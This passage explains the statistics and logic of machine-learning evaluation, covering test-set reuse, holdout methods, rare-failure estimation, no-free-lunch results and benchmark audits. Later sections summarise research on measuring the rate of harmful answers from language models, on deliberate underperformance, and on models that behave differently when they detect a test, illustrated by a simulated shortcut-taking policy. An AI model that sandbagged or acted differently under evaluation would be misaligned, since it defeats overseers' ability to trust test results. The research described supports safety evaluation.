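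The usual remedy is the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several things happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. For *k* networks fixed in advance, this gives

$$P(\text{any of the } k \text{ scores is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

For 1,000 networks and 100 questions, the 95 per cent error bar is 23 points, so a score of 66 is compatible with guessing. With 10,000 questions, the error bar is about 2.3 points for 1,000 networks, compared with 1.4 for a single network. A million networks would raise it only to 3.0, because it depends on the number of networks, *k*, only through its logarithm. The bound covers all the scores at once, so it holds whatever rule the researcher uses to pick a winner.

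"Fixed in advance" means that someone could have written down the whole list of networks before seeing any test results. A researcher who trains one network for each of 1,000 combinations of settings and then tests them all meets this condition. Most development doesn't meet it. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes competitors who adjust their current approach after a good score and try a different one after a poor score. The next network then depends on the test items, even though nobody has trained on them.

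The union bound here must cover every network that the team might have tested if the scores had come out differently. A test with *n* items has *n* + 1 possible scores, and each could have led to a different next network. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) puts the number of possibilities at $(n+1)^{k-1}$ after *k* rounds. With 10,000 items, the error bar is then 6.6 points for the tenth network and 68 points for the thousandth, whose score is therefore almost useless. The same work shows that the bound improves if the networks resemble one another.

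### How much damage reuse can do

Blum and Hardt describe a simple procedure that produces large errors, so the large error bars are not just the result of a clumsy way of counting. A contestant submits *k* random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and combines them by majority vote into a final entry.

With 1,000 random lists and 4,000 test items, about 500 lists survive. They average about 50.6 per cent on the test items because the contestant discarded the unlucky ones. These small advantages add up in the vote, giving the final entry a calculated test score of about 61 per cent. It does no better than chance on new items, so its true accuracy is 50 per cent. If all 1,001 entries had been fixed in advance, the union bound would have limited the gap between test score and true accuracy to 3.6 points. Only the last entry, which used the earlier scores,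 was not fixed in advance.

This can also happen to an honest researcher. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so there was nothing to learn. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, checked them against the held-out set, and kept those that passed. A classifier built from 500 such attributes scored over 63 per cent on the held-out set.

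In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) describe how far held-out scores can be from true performance when *k* networks are tested on the same *n* examples. In general, the worst error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ if the networks are fixed in advance, and to $\sqrt{k/n}$ if they are chosen in response to earlier scores. They also proved that the second error is smaller for tasks with many classes. With *m* classes and a moderate number of attempts, it is roughly $\sqrt{k/(mn)}$. A random guess among 1,000 classes is nearly always wrong, so scores vary less by chance and repeated attempts can inflate them less.

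Feldman and colleagues tried to exploit ImageNet's test set, which then had 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. They gave their procedure the predictions of a good existing network so that it could focus on the most likely answers. After receiving 5,000 test scores, their best attempt inflated the score by about 3 points. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later gave efficient procedures that reach the theoretical maximum, apart from logarithmic factors.

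These results describe the worst case. Feldman and colleagues think a well-intentioned researcher is unlikely to arrive at their more elaborate procedures by accident, and replications with newly collected test images have found that the best networks still perform fairly well. The theory shows only that Hoeffding's inequality no longer rules out a large error when people use earlier scores to choose networks.

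### The reusable holdout

A researcher could avoid the problem by collecting new test items for every network, but this is expensive. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a program that stands between the researcher and the held-out set. The researcher can use the training set freely but never sees the held-out items or their exact scores. For each network submitted, the program, called Thresholdout, does the following:

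1. It calculates the network's score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, it reports the training score.
3. If the difference is above the threshold, it reports the held-out score with a small random amount added, and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The program also adds a random amount to the threshold so that the researcher can't work out the held-out score from where the answers change.

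Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a network scores 95 per cent in training and 94 on the held-out set, the program reports 95. The researcher learns only that the training score is close to the held-out score, which is very little information about the held-out items. If the held-out score is 85, the program might report 85.6 and reduce the budget. The noise, 0.6 points in this case, limits what the researcher can learn about the held-out items from that answer.

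The proof uses *differential privacy*, a concept from research on protecting personal records. A procedure has this property if replacing any single item in the data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where ε is small. Hoeffding's inequality requires that the network not depend on the test items, but Dwork and colleagues showed that a similar bound holds if the dependence on each item is weak enough. If the researcher's whole interaction with the held-out set is differentially private, the chance that the resulting network's held-out score is off by more than ε is at most $6e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$. For 10,000 items, this gives an error bar of 2.2 points, not much worse than the 1.4 points for a network that does not depend on the test set.

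For Thresholdout itself, they proved that with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true value until the budget runs out, provided that the number of held-out items is at least a constant times

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}$$

Here *m* is the number of questions and *B* is the budget. Since *m* appears only inside logarithms, the researcher can ask a very large number of questions if few of them reveal overfitting to the training set. The required number of held-out items grows faster with *B* than with *m*. Hardt says the number of permitted uses grows roughly as the square of the number of held-out items.

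In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false score of 63 per cent. But Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the settings in that experiment, a threshold of 0.04 and a noise setting τ of 0.01, were lower than the proof requires. The simpler of the two budget formulas in the 2015 paper is $\tau^2 n$. With n = 10,000 held-out items and τ = 0.01, it allows exactly one answer from the held-out set. Many modern networks get nearly all their training examples right, so every question about them uses up some of the budget unless their held-out score is also close to 100 per cent.

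Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, is designed for competitions. It reports a new score only if that score beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Because a score can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, there are far fewer possible histories to count. The error grows only with the cube root of a logarithm of the number of entries, however the contestant chooses them. Blum and Hardt suggest that this may partly explain why ordinary reuse often does little harm, because a researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new network clearly beats the old one is more or less following the Ladder's rule.

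Neither method replaced the ordinary held-out set, which Feldman and colleagues still described as the general practice in 2019. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a benchmark as a system in which researchers rank models on the test set and the models' builders compete, so the builders have an incentive to respond to earlier scores.

### Rare failures

An error bar of 1.4 points is good enough for comparing 80 per cent with 90. It is of little use for a failure that must almost never happen, since 1.4 per cent of a million uses is 14,000. When a test finds no failures at all, a more exact calculation is available. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. The largest *q* that would still produce a clean test at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

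$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30. With smaller samples it is too pessimistic. For six clean trials it gives 50 per cent, while the exact limit is 39.

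After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 300 in a million. It may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. If one of the 10,000 tests fails, the true rate could be as high as about 470 in a million.

This is a practical problem for language models because people use them so often. They also usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request many times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each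 request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests. The figures for Microsoft's Phi-4 were 1.0 and 27.1 per cent.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues reduced the number with *importance sampling*, an old statistical method for rare events. They sampled from an altered version of the model that produced harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how much less likely it was in the original model. A harmful answer that the altered version gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could measure a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

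The estimate applies to one exact wording. Another model rewrote each request in 25 ways, without trying to get around the tested model's safeguards, and some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the worst of the 25. Ten thousand independent answers to one wording are therefore still a sample of one when estimating the risk across the different ways people might ask.

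Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the highest probability of an unwanted behavior for any single request in a much larger set than the one tested. For each tested request, they measured the probability *p* that the model would produce the behavior, even if it had not yet done so. They then looked at how the highest *p* increased with the number of requests. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggested that −log *p* for the worst request should shrink as a power of the number of requests.

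In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests has a one in 100 million chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The exponent of ten has halved, from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst of 10,000 will cause a failure one time in 100, the worst of 100,000 one time in ten, and the worst of a million about one time in three. A test of 1,000 requests would probably have found no failures.

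Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly with requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent over a wider range of set sizes. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

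These forecasts depend on stronger assumptions than the 3/*n* rule. Both methods need later requests to come from the same distribution as the tested ones, but the forecasts also need the trend among the worst requests to continue beyond the data. Jones and colleagues fitted that trend to only the ten highest probabilities, so a few unusual requests could change it. They checked their forecasts on sets at most 1,000 times as large as the test set, and did not study users who change their requests in response to the model. Angell and colleagues also successfully forecast the risk from unseen requests, but they created the tested and unseen sets by randomly splitting one collection, which guaranteed that both had the same distribution. Their method also needs access to the model's weights and relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

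### Kinds of item, reasons and other distributions

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the number of right and wrong answers. If a network gets 9,500 of 10,000 test items right, the error bar is the same whether the 500 errors are scattered at random or consist of every test item of one kind.

A researcher can calculate a separate score for each kind of item, but the error bars are wider because each score rests on fewer items. A kind that makes up 1 per cent of the 10,000 test items has only 100 items and an error bar of 14 points. If the researcher divides the test into 20 equal groups and wants all 20 error bars to hold at once, the union bound gives 8 points for each. The researcher must also choose the groups before seeing the errors, because picking a group for its low score biases the estimate, as picking a network for its high score does.

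The inequality also does not depend on how the network reached its answers. An answer that is right because of an accidental feature of the test items counts as much as any other, and networks that compute different functions can have identical scores. The accuracy estimate is still valid in these cases, as long as new inputs come from the same source as the test items.

The guarantee no longer applies if the source of the inputs changes. Suppose a network has a true accuracy of 99 per cent on the source of its test items, and 10 per cent of later inputs are of a kind that the source never produced. If the network does as well as before on the familiar inputs, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 89.1 to 99.1 per cent, depending on how many of the new ones it gets right.

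When only the mix of item types changes, separate scores for each type predict the new accuracy better than the overall score does. A network that gets 98 per cent of common items and 60 per cent of rare ones right scores 94.2 per cent overall if one item in ten is rare. If half of the later inputs are rare, its accuracy will fall to 79 per cent. This calculation assumes that the network's accuracy on each type stays the same, which a test on data from the old source can't establish.

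## Logical limits: why a finite test leaves several learned functions possible

A statistical guarantee limits how often a network is wrong on inputs from one source, but it doesn't identify the function that the network computes. No finite test can do that without further assumptions if some inputs remain untested. If a function fits all the test results, changing its output for one untested input produces a different function that fits them equally well. This is called *underdetermination*, which means that the evidence is compatible with more than one hypothesis.

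The rule of 78 and the version with an exception at 147 agree on the other 17 legal patterns, so a network that has learned either version gets a perfect score on a test of those 17. *Learning the Past Tense*, Rumelhart and McClelland's chapter on their simulations, gives working weights for both versions, so the network's small size doesn't rule either out.

Eight output units can form 256 patterns, so 256 functions on the legal inputs give the same outputs for the 17 tested patterns and differ only on pattern 147. Testing 147 would show which of these functions the network computes, but the network also accepts 238 illegal inputs. An experimenter could test all of these too, but most networks have too many possible inputs to test them all. Even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2<sup>784</sup> possible versions, or about 10<sup>236</sup>.

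Random testing rules out some functions but can still leave more than one possible. If each test item is equally likely to be any of the 18 legal patterns, a test of 53 items has a 95 per cent chance of including 147 at least once. A random test will therefore probably distinguish two functions that differ on a large share of a source's inputs, but two functions may both pass if they differ only on inputs that the source produces very rarely or never.

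### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave this problem a well-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that by "plus" she has always meant addition, and not another function, "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

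All her earlier sums fit both functions. If she had meant quus, the right answer now would be 5.

Nelson Goodman posed a related riddle about prediction in the 1950s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that past observations always contain several patterns, which give conflicting predictions when extended.

Kripke's sceptic goes further and asks what fact about the person makes it true that she meant plus. Kripke rejected the reply that addition is the simpler hypothesis, because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if some fact already makes one of them true. For a frozen network that starts each item in the same state, there is a fact about what it would output for each input, although the tester hasn't seen most of those outputs.

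His doubt also applies when researchers describe what a network has learned. Suppose a network adds small numbers correctly and gets large ones wrong. Researchers could say that it learned addition imperfectly, or that it learned a different function perfectly. Even a complete list of its outputs wouldn't show which description is correct.

### No free lunch

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that no learning procedure is better than another at picking the right function from those that fit, when results are averaged over all possible functions with equal weight. He counted errors only on inputs outside the training set and scored each answer as right or wrong. Results of this kind are known as *no-free-lunch theorems*.

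The twelve training patterns and six held-out patterns of the rule of 78 show why. To keep the numbers small, suppose it is certain that the first two active units stay the same. The only question for each held-out pattern is whether the last unit swaps or stays. There are then 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible functions, and all of them fit the training set. A procedure that always predicts a swap does as follows:

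| Held-out patterns right | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 1 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 |

Its average is three out of six. A procedure that always predicts no swap has the same table, and so does one that predicts a swap for only some patterns.

Under this kind of averaging, testing some of the held-out patterns doesn't help predict which procedure will do better on the rest. Suppose the experimenter tests four of the six, and "swap" gets all four right while "no swap" gets none. Four functions remain possible for the last two patterns, and across them each procedure averages one right out of two. Wolpert made the same point about *cross-validation*, which splits the data repeatedly into training and validation parts and chooses the procedure with the lowest validation error. Averaged over all functions, cross-validation does no better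 than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the procedure with the highest validation error.

The result depends on how the experimenter scores the answers. Wolpert noted in an earlier working paper that procedures do differ on average under squared error. If the true value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a guess of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, while a guess of 0 or 1 averages 0.5. A procedure that always guesses 0.5 therefore has a lower average error than one that guesses 0 or 1, even though it learns nothing.

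### Simplicity and the bias of training

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that if all functions are equally likely, the training data provide no evidence about the right answers for other items. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that treating all functions as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all procedures do equally badly.

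A high held-out score is evidence against the assumption that all functions are equally likely. Under that assumption, a network would get about half of 10,000 new yes-or-no items right, and by Hoeffding's inequality, its chance of getting 9,500 or more right would be below one in 10<sup>1,700</sup>. Someone who kept the assumption after seeing such a score would have to call the score a coincidence and still expect the network to get only half of the remaining items right.

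Wolpert had already argued in 1996 that changing the assumptions doesn't remove the problem. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he repeats that, loosely speaking, each of two procedures does better than the other under equally many weightings of the possible functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that counting all these weightings equally needs justification, just as weighting all functions equally does, and that Wolpert has not justified it. They defend the weaker claim that every procedure that uses only data fails on some task where another procedure succeeds. Every such procedure therefore needs a bias, a tendency to choose some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

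Neural networks have a useful bias towards simple patterns. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Fewer than one string in 500 can be produced by a program at least ten digits shorter than the string itself, because there aren't enough short programs. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) found that real datasets, by contrast, can be compressed a great deal, and that neural networks, including untrained language models with random weights, favour patterns of low complexity. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), a bias towards simplicity gives no advantage averaged over all functions, but can give much better results than chance if the true function is likely to be fairly simple.

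This makes some functions more plausible than others, but the preferred function may still be wrong. The rule with one exception takes only slightly longer to describe than the rule alone. When Rumelhart and McClelland trained their network on all 18 patterns, including the exception, 147, it still gave the regular answer to 147 after ten passes. After 40 passes it still got 147 wrong more than half the time. Anyone who preferred the rule would have mispredicted the network's final answer. The bias may also fail to single out one function. In the earlier example, the same procedure learned functions that differed on illegal inputs, depending on the presentation order.

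### Identifying which inputs a network uses

A finite test can identify a function if researchers know it belongs to a small enough family, just as two points identify a straight line. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to tests that change an input and check whether the output changes as it should.

They asked models that process both video and text to estimate the speed of a droplet falling past a ruler. The correct speed is the number of pixels the droplet moves per frame, *m*, times the length that each pixel represents, *c*, times the number of frames per second, φ. The theorem assumes that the model's estimate has the form

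$$\pi = \kappa\, m^{\theta_1} c^{\theta_2} \varphi^{\theta_3}$$

An exponent of 0 means that the model ignores that input. For a correct estimate, all three exponents are 1. If the experimenter multiplies the inputs by $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the estimate changes by a factor *r*, where

$$\log r = \theta_1\log a_1 + \theta_2\log a_2 + \theta_3\log a_3$$

Each kind of change gives one linear equation, so finding three exponents takes at least three independent changes. In general, *n* inputs require at least *n* independent changes. The table shows the factor by which the estimate would change under four possible models.

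| Inputs the model uses | Ruler labels doubled | Frame enlarged to twice its size | Stated frame rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All except the ruler | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All except the frame rate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Enlarging the frame doubles the number of pixels the droplet moves but halves the length each pixel represents, so the correct speed stays the same. Doubling the ruler labels alone can't distinguish a model that doesn't use the ruler from one that uses none of its inputs. Testing the enlarged frame as well distinguishes those two, but can't show whether a model uses the frame rate. Multiplying the ruler labels by ten instead of two doesn't help, because it gives a multiple of the same equation.

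This limit applies to any system, whether or not it responds to being tested. A model that ignores an input because of a flaw has the same exponents as one trained to ignore it.

Three changes are enough only if the assumed formula holds, and it did not hold for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models that Khanbayov and colleagues tested. Halving the ruler labels implied an exponent of 0.33 and doubling them implied −0.31, so no single exponent fits both. Without a formula of this kind, a rival function can again differ at any untested input.

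Khanbayov and colleagues also calculated a baseline that doesn't need the formula. The test used three ruler scales equally often, and the scales were far enough apart that no reading could be right for two of them. If nothing else in the input indicates which scale applies, a model that ignores the ruler can be right at most a third of the time, by always giving the same reading. A score of 33 per cent would therefore be no evidence that a model reads the ruler. The three models they tested got at most one reading right out of about 240, because they mostly reported round numbers that matched none of the scales.

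### Why a low score doesn't show that an ability is missing

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) studies what a test can show about a system's abilities, and describes the system and its evaluator by the inputs each can tell apart. The theory assumes that a system keeps no record of earlier inputs and gives the same reply to any two inputs it can't distinguish. The theory treats any random choice as part of the input.

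A system that can't distinguish two inputs with no acceptable reply in common must fail at least one of them if the evaluator presents both. For example, a network for the rule of 78 that responds identically to 247 and 248 will always get one of them wrong. But a system that makes all the evaluator's distinctions and some finer ones can reply exactly like a system that makes only the evaluator's. Passing a test can therefore show which distinctions a system must be making, but not that it makes no others.

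In Mahran's example, an evaluator reads only the final digit of a worked solution. One system reads both the reasoning and the digit, and another reads only the digit. If both reply with the same digit, the evaluator can't tell them apart. A system that misreads 8 as 3 will fail once the evaluator has tried both digits. Adding a second evaluator who checks whether the reasoning is valid lets the first system show that it can read the reasoning too. But if it keeps replying as before, it still looks like the system that reads only the digit.

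Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argued in 2024 that tests don't establish an upper limit on a system's abilities, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring an ability out. For example, a language model might fail a task with no examples in the prompt but succeed with five, without having concealed anything. Mahran's result doesn't require a system to detect a test either, and it also covers a network that makes a distinction internally but never uses it in its replies.

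Deliberate underperformance is a special case. Mahran concludes that a safety argument based only on behaviour must assume the system is cooperating if it claims that the system lacks an ability. Treating every failure as concealment wouldn't solve the problem, because it would flag systems that are simply weaker and miss one that successfully imitates the evaluator's level.

Researchers can get around the theorem by changing the network, as in the unlearning experiments where retraining brought back facts that had seemed lost. They can also detect an imperfect imitation, although replies that differ from those expected don't by themselves show an intention to conceal. In practice, the theory is also limited because it treats distinctions as all or nothing, while networks often tell inputs apart only to some degree. It also counts a system that can copy its input as making every possible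 distinction, so the established minimum gives little information about the competence of many language models.

### When responses can depend on the test setting

A network may respond differently to the same question because something in the input, such as the formatting or an unusual instruction, indicates a test. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) calls this statistical dependence *evaluation awareness*, whether or not the network is acting strategically. Santos-Grueiro examines whether tests can establish *alignment*, meaning here that a model behaves as its developers intend in every situation.

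The theorem assumes that the tester observes a finite set of interactions, that a model's responses may depend on cues to the test setting, and that two possible models respond identically throughout the test but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the test cannot tell the two models apart. The proof is that both models have the same probability of giving each response in the test, so any test record is as likely under one as under the other.

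The last assumption provides a rival model that agrees with the other model on every tested case, just as the rule with one exception did. The conclusion would follow even if neither model responded to cues, so in this respect the theorem applies to any finite test. Cues matter because they let the rival behave very differently in ordinary use, even when the questions are the same.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without falling into lava. Guardrails were always visible in the test setting but present only half the time in the other. One policy always took a cautious route, while another took a risky shortcut when guardrails were missing. In 100,000 simulated runs in each setting, the cautious policy failed 0.009 per cent of the time in the test and the shortcut policy 0.008 per cent. In the other setting, those rates were 0.024 and 48.381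 per cent. A policy that failed that often regardless of guardrails would have had only about one chance in 700 of passing ten tests, but 100,000 test runs didn't reveal the shortcut policy's failures because guardrails were always present.

Tests that resemble ordinary use more closely limit this kind of difference. Let *I* be the amount of information that everything the model observes gives about whether it is in a test, measured in natural units, with tests and ordinary use equally likely. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any kind of response can then differ between the two settings by at most

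$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

If the only information about the setting is a cue that identifies it correctly 55 per cent of the time, *I* is about 0.005 and the difference is at most 10 percentage points. This limit is too loose to rule out rare, serious failures. To guarantee a difference below one in a million, *I* would have to be less than 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, and any difference between the questions in the two settings would count towards *I*.

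The theorem also doesn't apply if researchers know a model can't represent the relevant cues, or if they can observe differences in its internal computation. Another possible objection is that ordinary training favours simple functions and so is unlikely to produce one that behaves differently in tests. Santos-Grueiro replies that about 1,500 training examples were enough to produce such behaviour in a small language model. Those examples explicitly rewarded the behaviour, so the result shows that ordinary training methods can produce it, but not how often it arises when nobody trains for it.

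## Audits of test sets: reuse, leakage and replication

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a test set only if its items come from the intended source and had no influence on the network. Researchers usually assume both conditions hold, but they can check them by collecting new test items and comparing the scores, searching the training data for test items, or splitting the data differently.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

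By 2019, researchers had been tuning networks against the same test images for almost ten years, using CIFAR-10, which contains tiny images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs. In theory, so much reuse could have made the scores almost meaningless. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both and ran existing networks on them (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

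"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The researchers followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original creators had used. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in the same period as the originals, paid online workers to pick out those that showed each class, and kept 10,000.

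Every network did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best network dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. But the ranking on ImageNet hardly changed. The best network on the original images came third on the new ones, and AlexNet, a much older design, stayed in 64th place.

The drop has three possible causes. Let $A_S$ be a network's accuracy on the old test set and $A_D$ its true accuracy on the source of that set, and let $S'$ and $D'$ be the new set and its source. Then

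$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The gap between scores on the old and new test sets combines inflation from reusing the old set, the effect of any difference between the sources of the two sets, and luck in drawing the new items. Luck explains very little of the gap, because 10,000 images give an error bar of about one percentage point.

Recht and colleagues found that gaps in accuracy between networks were wider on the new test images than on the old ones. Two networks 10 points apart on the old ImageNet images were about 11 points apart on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 a 10-point lead grew to about 17. This is evidence against reuse as the main cause of the drop in scores. The designers of the newest networks had the most old scores to respond to, so reuse should have made those networks lose the most accuracy and narrowed their lead.

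The remaining explanation is a difference between the sources, and a second experiment showed how small a difference is enough. Recht and colleagues knew what share of the workers had picked each candidate photograph as an example of its class. They built three correctly labeled ImageNet test sets from the same pool, using a different rule for each set to select photographs by this share.

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy |
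|---|---|---|
| Match the shares in the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest shares in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed the average score by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest networks designed since AlexNet. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues pointed out a flaw in the first rule, which gave the main result. Each share was based on only about ten workers' responses, so some images matched the old ones by chance but were harder to recognize. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

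Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse may still have inflated all the old scores by a similar amount, which would not change the ranking. To measure this inflation, researchers need two test sets from exactly the same source, only one of which the designers have used.

### Reuse in competitions and in ordinary tuning

Kaggle randomly divides each competition's test set into a public and a private part and scores entries on both. Contestants submit answers for the whole set, but until the competition ends, the public ranking shows only the scores on the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions.

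The largest of the competitions scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test items. Its public and private scores were nearly equal throughout, although the union bound would permit a gap of up to 94 points between the public score and the true accuracy if each submission could depend on all earlier scores. Among the top tenth of submissions in the four largest competitions, the typical gap between public and private scores was at most about one point, and in one of these competitions the private scores were higher.

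There were traces of overfitting. Statistically significant gaps were more common among the best submissions than among the teams' first submissions, as one would expect if contestants had adapted to the public items. But with so many test items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had large average gaps, and all five had problems with their data. In one, the split was not properly random, and another had only 90 public items. A third had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people, a weakness it shared with Bledsoe's test characters, which came from ten writers. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse.

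The effect may be small partly because researchers test similar networks. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* compared 66 ImageNet networks in pairs. On average, two networks were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their errors were independent. When two networks fail on nearly the same images, a test set that happens to overstate one's accuracy also overstates the other's, so testing the second adds little risk of another misleading score. For networks fixed in advance, the ordinary union bound allows about 257,000 to be tested on 50,000 images with every score within one percentage point of the network's true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

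In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned on the test set to measure how much this inflates scores. They used eight network designs on each of five benchmarks, with 30 runs per design on each benchmark. In each run, they split the data afresh and trained networks with 30 random combinations of settings, for a total of 36,000 networks. They then picked the network with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. The inflation is the second network's test score minus the first's.

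| Benchmark | Examples available | Average inflation | Designs that overtook a rival, if only they used the test set | The same, if all designs used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 2,767 | 1.8 points | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 1.1 points | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 1.3 points | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
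| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.6 points | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 points | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

For 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. It was smallest on the benchmark with the most data. The best design was the same whichever set the researchers used for tuning, as long as they treated all the designs alike. But a team that tunes on the test set while its rivals don't can easily rank higher than it should.

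The result covers a mild form of reuse, because the 30 combinations were chosen at random, without regard to earlier scores, and every design had the same number of tries. A laboratory with the resources to run 1,000 tries would presumably gain more from the test set than one with the resources to run 30.

### Leakage and holding out whole sources

Reuse of a test set affects a network only through its designers' choices, while *leakage* can affect the training itself. Leakage occurs when the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data creates a link between inputs and answers that won't exist when the network is used. Bledsoe's experiment from the 1960s avoided one common form by testing on writers whose characters he had not used in training. If he had shuffled the characters before splitting them, nearly every writer would have appeared in both sets, and the score would have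 measured how well his method reads new characters from writers it was trained on.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, collected 20 papers, from 17 fields, that reported mistakes in their own field's use of machine learning. All 20 described leakage, and together they identified 329 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound, partly because many errors are visible only in a study's code. The count doesn't show how common leakage is, because they looked for fields where someone had already found a problem.

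A random split can also mislead when each dataset has its own style. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied classifiers that use a language model's activations to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to trick a language model into ignoring its instructions. Fomin assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one.

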